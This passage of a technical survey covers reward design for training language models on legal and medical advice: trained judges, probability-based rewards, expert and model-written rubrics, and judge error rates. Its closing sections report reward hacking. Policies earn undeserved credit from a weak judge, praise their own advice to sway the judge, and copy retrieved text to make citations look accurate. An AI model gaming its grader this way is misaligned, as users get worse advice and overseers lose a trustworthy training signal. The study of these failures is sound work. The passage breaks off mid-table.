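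### A judge trained on exam questions

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared these three rewards on ExamQA, a collection of 638,000 university-level exam questions from China with answers by subject experts. The collection covers at least 48 subjects, and basic medicine and law were the two largest in the 6,000-question test set. The questions were originally multiple-choice, but Su and colleagues removed the options so that the policy had to write the answer itself. They also used a model to translate everything into English.

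To build the judge, they first trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 40,000 of the questions, with a model ten times larger, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, grading its answers. They saved four answers per question along with the verdicts, then trained another 7B model to reproduce those 160,000 verdicts, so nobody had to label anything by hand. Because the saved answers came from a policy that was still learning, they contained the kinds of mistakes and messy formatting that the judge would have to grade later.

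Su and colleagues then trained new policies on other questions from the collection. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly under GRPO and two related procedures, REINFORCE and RLOO. For comparison, the untrained policy scored 15.0% and a policy trained to imitate the reference answers scored 23.1%.

| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 24.2 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
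| 72B judge, yes or no | 26.6 | 28.4 | 25.5 |
| 72B judge, soft | 30.3 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| 7B judge, yes or no | 27.3 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| 7B judge, soft | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 |

Soft rewards beat yes-or-no rewards in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.3 points, probably because the questions were hard. A policy that gets 15% right will often produce a group with no correct answer, and it learns nothing from rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0. Soft rewards of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 give GRPO advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, so the policy still learns which attempt the judge rated closest. On school mathematics, where the untrained policy already got 43% right, soft rewards from the 7B judge did slightly worse than yes-or-no rewards under every procedure tested.

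Training the judge also mattered. When an off-the-shelf 7B model supplied the soft rewards under REINFORCE, the policy's accuracy ended at 10.9%, lower than before training, probably because that model assigned low probabilities even to correct answers. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the trained judge but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact match.

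The gains may be somewhat inflated, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both graded the test and supplied the verdicts used to train the 7B judge. Soft rewards also did better on three outside benchmarks of general knowledge, where the RLOO policy trained with them averaged 34.0%, against 31.7% with exact match. That gain of 2.3 points is smaller than the 3.7 points on ExamQA.

Su and colleagues also compared the 72B model's verdicts with human ones on 500 test answers. The model had an expert's answer to compare each one against. Its verdicts matched the human ones on 92.9% of the answers overall and on 93.7% in the social sciences, which include law. Agreement was lowest, at 89.1%, in the group that includes medicine.

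These results depend on having an expert answer that is short enough to compare. The ExamQA references averaged about four words, and the judge read only the last line of each response. Removing the answer options also made some questions vaguer. One asks what an activity in which students "bomb" each other with compliments "belongs to", and the reference is "Self-awareness guidance". A student who sees the options can pick that one, but a policy that doesn't might reasonably write "building self-esteem" and get no reward. The judge beat exact match by 8 to 16 points on two collections with longer references, but Su and colleagues compared its judgments with people's only on the exam questions. The method looks well suited to parts of advice that have one short answer, such as the deadline for an appeal or the maximum dose of a drug, but much less suited to the advice as a whole.

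### The policy's own probability of the reference

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, did without a judge altogether. In their method, VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning, and the training program then inserts the reference where the policy's answer would go. The reward is the probability that the policy would have written exactly that answer:

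reward = π(reference | question, reasoning)

Here π is the policy's probability. If the policy has a 30% chance of writing the reference answer after its reasoning, exact match gives a reward of 1 in three tries out of ten on average and 0 in the others, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same as long as only one wording counts as correct, and VeriFree's steadier reward makes training less noisy.

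On the law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, an 8B model scored 31.4% before training, 35.4% after training with a judge and 37.3% after training with VeriFree. On the health questions, it scored 60.4%, 64.9% and 64.3%, respectively. With two smaller models, VeriFree again did better in law and the judge did better in health. The differences are mostly small, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from advising a client.

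Long references are a problem because token probabilities multiply. If the policy assigns each token a probability of 0.9, a six-token reference has a probability of 0.53 and a hundred-token reference has a probability of 0.00003. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only references shorter than seven tokens.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, averaged the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In their example, three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, perhaps because the policy has become slightly less likely to use a synonym, the product grows fivefold but the average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtracted the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, so the policy gets no reward for answers it could have predicted from the question alone. RLPR scored an average of 53.6% over seven benchmarks, against 49.4% for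 VeriFree and 52.0% for a policy trained with a judge.

Averaging token probabilities has a drawback for legal text, where one word can reverse the meaning. Suppose the reference is "The claim is not time barred", each word is one token, and the policy gives every word except "not" a probability of 0.9. "Not" might get 0.95 if the policy's reasoning supports the reference and 0.05 if it points the other way. Between those two cases, the average falls only from 0.91 to 0.76, while the product falls from 0.56 to 0.03. A difference in phrasing could easily change the average by more than that.

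For long references, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) recommend using the logarithm of the probability as the reward in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. The logarithm turns a tiny product of probabilities into a sum of manageable numbers. It was the only reward of this family that worked in all their tests, but on long answers it did no better than plain imitation of the references. The policy's reasoning also shrank early in training and stayed short, so the reward was no longer teaching it to reason and was mostly teaching it to reproduce text.

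Later methods keep the same basic idea. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the log-probability, and *DARL* (2026) tries to encourage more diverse answers. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) objects that VeriFree and RLPR were tested only on answers of about ten words, so it is unclear whether they work for answers as long as a letter of advice.

### False rejections in statute questions

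*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that are closer to real legal advice. Members of the public had sent these questions about fire-safety law to South Korea's National Fire Agency, and the agency's official replies served as reference answers. GPT-4o answered the questions and separately marked each answer correct or incorrect against the official reply. Two of the researchers then also graded GPT-4o's answers, with the relevant statutes at hand.

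| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%. People accepted 72.0% of the answers, so the judge rejected 15% of those.

Chae and colleagues give two contrasting explanations. They say the judge failed accurate answers that were less specific than the reference, but their review of individual cases found that most false rejections occurred when the official reply was brief and the answer gave more detail. One person asked whether a car ramp open to the outside air could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp might fall under an exemption for places such as barns, where moving air keeps detectors from working, and advised checking with the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight exemptions, including that one. The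 judge rejected the answer, but the researchers accepted it. The judge's verdict is defensible because the person asked about a ramp and would have to work out which of the eight exemptions applied. Some of the 10.8% may therefore reflect real disagreement about what makes an answer useful.

This judge's errors depend on how much detail an answer gives, and a policy can learn to avoid that kind of error. It would probably do so by writing at the same level of detail as the agency's replies, whether or not that helps the person asking. If the errors were random, training would still work, because with a false-pass rate of 3% (0.9 out of 28.0) and a false-fail rate of 15%, the learning signal would keep about 82% of its strength.

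### One reference for two defensible answers

Lawyers could disagree about the conclusion in a simplified version of the ramp question. The rule exempts places open to the outside air where a detector could not work. One lawyer might say that an open ramp is plainly such a place. Another might say that being open is not enough, and that the owner needs detectors until the fire station agrees that they would not work there. Suppose the only reference is "The ramp is exempt", and the policy writes four answers. The soft rewards are invented but plausible.

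| Answer | Sound? | Yes or no | Advantage | Soft reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Exempt, because moving air would keep detectors from working | Yes | 1 | +1 | 0.95 | +1.06 |
| B. Not exempt until the fire station agrees that moving air would keep detectors from working | Yes | 0 | −1 | 0.10 | −0.92 |
| C. Exempt, because a ramp is not part of the building | No | 1 | +1 | 0.90 | +0.94 |
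| D. Not exempt, because the rule has no exemptions | No | 0 | −1 | 0.03 | −1.08 |

Training makes answer C more likely and answer B less likely, although B is sound and C rests on an invented reason. The soft reward hardly changes this, because the judge is confident about the comparison it has to make.

Using the policy's own probability of the reference answer as the reward can be worse still, because a better argument for the other defensible answer, B, lowers the reward. Careful reasoning towards B makes the reference very improbable and might receive 0.05, while muddled reasoning that settles nothing might leave the reference at 0.5 and receive ten times as much.

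### Exam keys and court decisions

Answer C also shows why a correct outcome does not certify the reasoning behind it. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a 7B model for Chinese law on multiple-choice questions, with the exam key as the reference. They used GRPO with this reward:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1. For legal validity, a judge scores the reasoning 0, 1 or 2, following instructions that cover the use of legal rules and proper citation. A well-formatted response earns 1.0 if it picks the right option with worthless reasoning, but only 0.3 if it picks the wrong option with excellent reasoning. The validity score has a real effect only when all the attempts at a question are right or all are wrong, because the accuracy term is then the same for every attempt and cancels out.

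Guessing makes this worse. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. On average, it gets 55% right, and more than a quarter of those correct answers are lucky guesses, which earn full reward when the reward is based on accuracy.

Some of the explanations that the model imitated before this stage were also written with the correct answer in view. When the larger model DeepSeek-R1 had answered a question wrongly, Cai and colleagues sometimes gave the question and the correct option to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and asked it for an explanation. Although they told it not to derive its analysis from the answer, explanations written this way may teach a model to justify a known conclusion more than to find an unknown one.

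Accuracy on 800 held-back exam questions rose from 29.9% to 33.3% after imitation and to 35.6% after training by reward. Accuracy improved more when the reward included the validity score than when it covered only accuracy and format. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the step-by-step reasoning, so the gain shows only that the model picks the right options more often.

Court decisions are even easier to guess because many have only two outcomes. GPT-5.4's correct predictions in the freedom-of-expression cases did not show that it had reasoned thoroughly. Unlike an exam key, a judgment gives reasons, which developers can turn into a tree of issues for a grader to check. But courts mostly address the parties' arguments, and a dissenting judge may reach the opposite result through good reasoning.

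Some probability-based methods can train a policy to contradict itself. Zhou and colleagues describe a policy that reasons its way to 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. Methods that always train the policy to write the reference answer will train it to write 6 after that reasoning. In law, the result would be an opinion that argues for a violation and then finds none. VeriFree reduces the problem by scaling this part of the update by the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer, which is low when the reasoning leads to a different one.

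### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to collect several references and accept an answer that matches any of them. For probability-based rewards, the program can add up the probabilities of the references. Zhou and colleagues saw a slight improvement when they added equivalent answers in mathematics, but those were the same answer in different notation. In law and medicine, the references have to come from experts who disagree, and finding them is expensive. If experts split 55% to 45%, two chosen at random will give the same view about half the time, and four will all give the same view about 13% of the time.

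Comparing answers claim by claim, as T-Tech did with its coverage score, gives answer B credit for the facts it shares with the reference. But someone has to check the reference's claims first, and the judge has more to assess in every answer. Claims that go beyond the reference need a separate check against the law or the medical evidence. Otherwise, a useful extra exemption and an invented one get the same score. If the reference's conclusion is one of the claims, B still loses credit for disagreeing with it.

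Developers can also tell the judge to accept equivalent answers more generously, though Su and colleagues instructed theirs to reject anything unclear or incomplete. A more lenient judge would accept more sound answers but also more wrong ones, and accepting a wrong answer can be the more harmful mistake. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment on code in which two sets of random errors weakened the learning signal equally. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

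Finally, an expert can write criteria based on the reference. For the ramp, the criteria might be that the answer names the exemption for places open to the air, says that it applies only where detectors could not work, and suggests asking the fire station. Answer A meets two of these, B meets all three, and C and D meet none, so both sound answers now score above both unsound ones. However, for every question an expert must judge which parts of the reference are essential, including whether to score the conclusion at all. Leaving out the conclusion works for the ramp, but would be a serious mistake for a question with only one right answer.

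## Turning expert criteria into a reward

Researchers call a list of criteria, like the three for the car ramp, a rubric. To turn a rubric into a reward, someone has to decide how much each criterion counts and how to combine a judge's verdicts into one number. These decisions affect training as much as the criteria do, because a reply that misses the most important point can still get the highest score.

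### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed a method that starts before training, when a language model writes a separate rubric for every prompt. The model receives the question and a reference answer and produces 7 to 20 criteria, each of which a grader should be able to mark without looking anything up. Every criterion belongs to one of four classes:

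- Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid.
- Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness.
- Optional criteria cover helpful extras.
- Pitfalls are mistakes that people often make on that particular question.

GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts. Half of the prompts concerned diagnosis and only 16% concerned treatment, where questions less often have a single right answer. The rubrics averaged between seven and eight criteria, close to the minimum.

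In one published example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose) and recommends starting with about 150 mEq. The rubric makes the formula and the 150 mEq figure essential, and also gives credit for showing the calculation and explaining why a partial dose is safer. A doctor who would start with a different partial dose therefore fails an essential criterion, as a sound answer about the ramp failed against a single reference, but still earns credit for the rest.

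During training, a judge applies the rubric in one of two ways. With the explicit sum, it marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program computes

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. A reply earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake, so pitfalls have to be worded positively. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes the mistake itself, so a judge that read it literally would add 0.9 for the omission.

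The alternative is a single overall score. The judge reads the reply together with all the criteria and their classes, then rates it from 1 to 10, and a program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. This avoids having to choose numerical weights, but it hides how the judge traded one criterion against another.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO for 300 steps. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

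### Two replies under the explicit sum

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for back pain and mentions having ibuprofen at home. Taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. A rubric for this question might have seven criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | 1.0 | no | yes |
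| Important: suggests paracetamol instead | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Important: lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Optional: suggests heat | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Optional: suggests gentle movement | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Optional: says how long back pain usually lasts | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Pitfall avoided: does not suggest stopping warfarin | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Total | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

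Reply A scores 3.2/4.2 = 0.76 and reply B scores 2.6/4.2 = 0.62. If these two replies made up a whole GRPO group, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and training would make reply A, which lacks the warning, more probable. This fault comes partly from the choice of weights, but adding up criteria has other faults too.

The weights could come from experts' choices instead. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes how to derive them from comparisons, where each choice between two answers rules out some sets of weights. A doctor who prefers reply B to reply A rules out the weights in the table. The criteria that both replies meet cancel out, which leaves the warning on one side and one important and three optional criteria on the other:

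essential weight > 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.6

So the warning would need a weight above 1.6, or the other criteria would have to count for less. More comparisons narrow the range, but they can also conflict, in which case no fixed set of weights reproduces the doctor's preferences. The study tested this method on 80 people who had compared AI answers, using one to eight choices from each, and found that the resulting weights still need a separate check against the person's other judgments.

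### What rubrics added on HealthBench

Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards on HealthBench, which grades responses against physicians' criteria. They held back 1,000 conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others. All the rubric rewards they compared used the single overall score.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, no other help | 23.9% |
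| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made with a reference | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about eight points over an unaided rating. A rubric made without a reference scored only 0.3 points higher than the reference alone, which is too little to establish a difference. Combining the two produced a clearer gain, with a rubric based on a reference scoring 4.2 points higher than the reference alone.

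The model-written rubrics also scored 1.1 points higher than the physicians' own, but this is weak evidence that models write better criteria than doctors. Gunjal and colleagues give no margin of error, and what appears to be the same set-up scored 37.2% in another of their comparisons. The two kinds of rubric are best treated as equal here. Equal performance would still be useful, because doctors could then write or check answers and leave the criteria to a model.

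The test probably overstates the benefit of every kind of rubric, because it awards points for meeting a list of criteria, and a policy trained on such lists learns to write answers that cover many points. The researchers acknowledge that the gains are larger when the training and test conversations come from the same collection. When they trained on their own 20,000 medical prompts instead, the rubric still beat an unaided rating by up to 31% in relative terms, but it beat a rating with a reference by only a small margin. In these main experiments, the single overall score did better than the explicit sum, and both beat a fixed list of four generic criteria (correct, complete, concise and useful).

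The weights seem to have mattered little. Removing the class labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were too vague to help because models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Averaging over 1,000 conversations may also hide the benefit of weights. A policy that occasionally omits a vital warning loses very little of its average score and may make up the loss by adding optional advice.

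### Criteria written by doctors and lawyers

HealthBench contains expert criteria for medicine. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *ClinConsensus*, where they compare it with their own Chinese test. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by a model, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion adds points for something a good reply should do or subtracts points for something it should not. GPT-4.1 marks the replies.

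For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 law and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work or their clients' questions. All the legal contributors had a law degree. The 500 legal tasks have 9,092 criteria in total, with 10 to 30 per task. Many of the tasks name a jurisdiction, which removes one source of disagreement between graders.

PRBench's authors did not choose weights directly. For each criterion, they first picked one of six levels, from "critically detrimental" to "critically important", and then a whole number within that level's range. The full scale runs from −10 to 10, without zero. In one example, a reply loses points for discussing a section of the US tax code that has nothing to do with the question. The score is

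score = total weight of all criteria met, including negative ones / total of the positive weights

If a task has positive criteria worth 10, 7, 7 and 3 points, a reply that meets the first two but makes a mistake worth −8 scores (10 + 7 − 8)/27, or 0.33. A reply that makes several mistakes can score below zero.

Rubrics as Rewards adds points for avoiding a mistake, while PRBench subtracts points for making one. If the pitfall in the warfarin rubric becomes a negative criterion, replies A and B score 0.70 and 0.52 instead of 0.76 and 0.62. This change shifts and scales the scores of all replies to the same prompt equally, so the advantages are identical once GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. T-Tech omits that division, in which case the negative version gives the prompt slightly more influence on training.

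A second expert reviewed and edited each PRBench rubric with its author. Independent experts then read every criterion and judged 93.9% of them accurate, relevant and well constructed. This is good evidence that individual criteria are sound, but much weaker evidence that a rubric is complete or that its weights are right. Experts who accept a criterion may also disagree about whether a reply meets it. When two experts marked the same replies to 101 tasks, their kappa was 0.59.

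A high rubric score may also require more than experts would write. ClinConsensus has 30 unweighted criteria for each of its 2,500 cases. When physicians from leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 of the cases, other physicians found that the answers met only 34% of the criteria. Eleven recent AI models met between 40% and 52% across the whole test, even though their grader, GPT-5.1, was stricter than physicians. Doctors probably leave out much that they consider obvious or unnecessary. A policy rewarded for meeting all 30 criteria would learn to include it, and its answers could become much longer than those a doctor would send a patient.

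Expert criteria are also slow to produce. Zheng and colleagues report that writing a case with its criteria took a physician 8 to 16 hours, depending on difficulty, and reviewing it took another 2 to 4. At an average of about 12 hours for writing alone, the 20,000 medical prompts in Rubrics as Rewards would have taken about 240,000 hours. Physicians can write enough criteria for a good test, but a training set of that size is hardly feasible without a model's help.

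A model that writes rubrics should have a good reference answer to work from. Without references, rubrics from six models led to HealthBench scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, and the largest models had only a small advantage. Giving one of them, o3-mini, the reference answers raised its result from 32.4% to 35.9%. The most efficient use of an expert's time may therefore be to write a sound answer, let a model turn it into criteria, and then correct the criteria that treat a matter of opinion as essential.

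### Rubrics for legal reasoning

There is less evidence from law. Scale AI, a data company that sells this kind of training and whose researchers produced both Rubrics as Rewards and PRBench, describes a small trial on court cases. The criteria for one tax dispute were whether the reasoning applied the right section of West Virginia's tax code, explained that the company was selling stock counts rather than data processing, and recognized that the court had ruled against the company. After training on 51 cases, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.5% on a test set of 41, compared with 71.8% before training and 76.9% for GPT-4.1. These percentages fit 31, 28 and 30 correct answers out of 39, not 41. The gain from training would then be three cases, and the lead over GPT-4.1 one case.

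*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study on Chinese law. It uses three dimensions of quality, defined with legal experts, that apply to any legal answer, instead of a new rubric for every prompt.

Style covers the wording, and a program scores it without using the question. The program compares the answer with 1,000 real Chinese court judgments on five features: mix of legal terms, use of subjective words, share of conjunctions, sentence lengths, and proportion of phrases that also occur in the judgments. The reward is the negative of the average distance from the judgments.

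The Element reward measures an answer's content. Without a reference answer, a judge model scores how well the answer handles the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision, each from 0 to 1. The reward is the average of the four scores.

Chain covers whether the reasoning steps are in order, complete, correct and free of repetition. If the task prescribes a sequence of steps, a program checks the answer against it. Otherwise a judge looks for specific defects, such as a missing link between a breach of contract and the loss.

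These scores were often equal for answers of different quality. Cai, Dai and colleagues therefore used them to build pairs of better and worse answers, and trained a reward model for each dimension to predict which answer in a pair was better. A reward model gives finer scores, so it can distinguish between answers with equal rubric scores. They then trained three policies from Qwen3-8B, one per dimension. The comparison in the fourth column of the table used a simpler reward, based on word overlap with a reference text for Style and on the correct final answer for the other two dimensions.

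| Test | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO, simpler reward | GRPO, LexReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (out of 10) | 3.08 | 7.32 | 8.43 | 8.54 |
| Element (%) | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| Chain (%) | 53.6 | 56.0 | 55.3 | 56.4 |

LexReward scored highest on all three tests, but its gain was large only on Element, which has the most objective answers, including the correct statute, the criminal charge, the length of a sentence and financial calculations. Accuracy on the calculations rose from 81.8% after imitation to 89.8% with LexReward, while the simpler reward lowered it to 75.8%. On Chain, which is closest to what a client would mean by good legal reasoning, LexReward gained only 0.4 points over imitation.

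It's also unclear how much the legal dimensions contributed. Skywork, an off-the-shelf reward model with no special training in law, was better than LexReward's model at picking the best of five answers on the Element test (68.0% against 66.3%) and almost as good on Chain (50.2% against 50.5%). Cai, Dai and colleagues point out that their model needed far less training data.

The value of the Style result depends on whether answers should resemble court judgments. Half of the Style test's score comes from a comparison with real court texts, so the test shows that the policy learned to sound like a court, not that its answers became more useful. Sounding like a court may be a sensible aim for a tool that drafts judgments, but a judgment justifies a decision to the parties and to higher courts, while advice helps a person decide what to do next. Sentences in the judgments average about 65 Chinese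 characters, and the reward falls if an answer's sentences are much shorter, even if a tenant with no legal training would find them easier to read. The formula also penalizes an answer about a single lease for leaving out legal terms it doesn't need, because it compares the answer with the mix of terms in 1,000 judgments on many subjects.

Style should probably be only a minor criterion in a reward for legal advice, such as whether the intended reader could follow the answer. A well-written answer can get full marks for style even if it cites a repealed statute. At T-Tech, the agent trained partly on a template of good style did better in offline comparisons but worse with customers.

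Cai, Dai and colleagues trained each policy on only one of the three dimensions, so they left open how to combine the dimensions. They did merge the three reward models into one, but the merged model was clearly worse than the specialized ones at judging Style and Chain.

### Criteria that change during training

A rubric written in advance can't cover everything a policy will produce. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards saying that limewater turns milky. A reply that says this gets full marks whether it adds irrelevant chemistry or the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The paper also cites an earlier project in which the policy learned to praise its own advice as highly relevant, which often convinced the judge.

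One method adds criteria during training. At each step, the current policy and an older version of it answer the prompt. A language model compares eight pairs of answers, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new criteria with weights. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain, which are added to the original human-written ones in the reward. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on tests of science and general questions. The expert training set did not include medicine or law.

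Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If an ideal rubric would contain everything that matters, then the error in a training step caused by an incomplete one has an upper limit:

error ≤ G × total weight of the missing criteria

G measures how strongly answer probabilities respond to changes in the model. If criteria with a total weight of 5 are missing and the comparison finds one worth 2, the limit falls by 40%. This assumes that the new criterion belongs in the ideal rubric and has the right weight. A criterion that rewards something irrelevant adds an error that the formula does not include.

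*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used changing criteria to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. For most prompts, a model searched for information on the question and used the results to write starting criteria, which gave it facts that a model working from memory might lack. These criteria stayed in use throughout training, while the same kind of model read each group of answers and added new ones. It added positive criteria for useful discoveries and negative criteria for bad behavior, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look more accurate.

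To keep the list short, the program dropped added criteria on which all the answers scored the same, and kept those with the largest standard deviation. This works well for GRPO but less well for safety. In a group of eight answers, a yes-or-no criterion that four answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that seven answers meet has 0.33. A criterion that catches a dangerous mistake in one of the eight answers could therefore be dropped in favor of one about layout, unless the ranking also takes the weights into account. The program also drops a criterion against a bad habit once none of the answers show the habit, even though it may return.

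DR Tulu scored 38.1% on HealthBench after imitation training and 52.8% after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage also rewarded searching, formatting and citations, so the 14.7-point gain can't be attributed to the changing criteria alone.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys later projects that extend this idea. *InfiMed-ORBIT*, a medical project, makes the criteria harder as training goes on. *SibylSense* replaces criteria that no longer separate good answers from bad, and *RLCER* has the policy write and apply its own criteria. *QUBRIC* argues for improving questions and criteria together because vague questions lead to vague criteria. This fits the finding that physicians disagree most when a prompt lacks context.

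Letting a policy write its own criteria seems risky in medicine and law, where a blind spot would affect both its answers and the criteria used to judge them. Even in the methods of Rezaei and Shao, a new criterion takes effect as soon as a model has written it, before any expert could read it. *RubricsTree*, another project in the survey, has a physician-led panel revise the criteria instead. A compromise that takes less expert time would be to fix the essential criteria in advance, let a model add only minor ones during training, and have experts review the additions that affect the reward most.

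## When the judge rewards wrong answers

Even when experts write a rubric carefully, a judge still has to decide whether each answer meets each criterion. Before training, developers usually test the judge by comparing its marks with experts' marks on a sample of answers.

For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three candidate judges grade GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 legal and financial tasks. The table gives each grader's kappa and macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights met and unmet criteria equally.

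| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did, and Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as the judge because it cost less. This level of agreement is good evidence that the judge can compare finished models on a test, but much weaker evidence that it is safe to train a policy against it.

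### What average agreement hides

Kappa treats random and systematic errors alike, even though random errors partly cancel out in training and systematic ones don't. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) borrow social science terms for this difference, calling a measurement unreliable if it has random errors and invalid if it has systematic ones. An expert who sometimes misreads an answer and a judge that always accepts a vague warning can have the same kappa, but only training on the judge's scores leads the policy to write vague warnings.

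Agreement between a judge and people also means less when the people's own marks are unreliable. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a finding that correlation between judges and people can look artificially high when the people are unsure how to mark. They also cite evidence that models often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions.

Another problem is that the test answers came from models that had never trained against the judge. Suppose a judge marks one criterion perfectly, except that it always accepts a particular stock phrase. If the phrase appears in 2% of answers that don't deserve the credit, the judge marks 98% of those answers correctly. But if GRPO samples 16 such answers per prompt, about 28% of groups will contain the phrase at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁶). In those groups, answers with the phrase score higher than others that are just as good,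 so training makes the phrase more common. Once most of these answers contain it, the judge will be marking most of them incorrectly.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts. The runs in each field differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that costs substantially more to run.

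For comparison, a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, without influencing the training. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%. The weak judge gave undeserved credit on 10.3% of all criteria and the strong judge on 4.8%.

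Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10 and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 4, the rate is 40%. A credit counts as wrong only if every panel model rejects it, so the measure is conservative by design.

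| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before training | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Best HealthBench score of the medical policy | 29.3% (step 200) | 31.9% (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

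Under the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The medical policy also lost some of its earlier gain on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25% of that gain, but their published scores give 19%. Training with the weak judge still left the policy well above its starting point.

The exploitation rate may have risen because the policy found more ways to earn undeserved credit, or because real improvements ran out and mistakes made up a larger share of what was new. The continued rise in reward suggests that the first cause played a part. More capable policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

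### Three kinds of mistaken credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe why the judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model to sort the descriptions into three types. The examples in this table are invented and concern the patient who takes warfarin and has ibuprofen at home.

| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Lists three signs of bleeding that need urgent care | Mentions only black stools |
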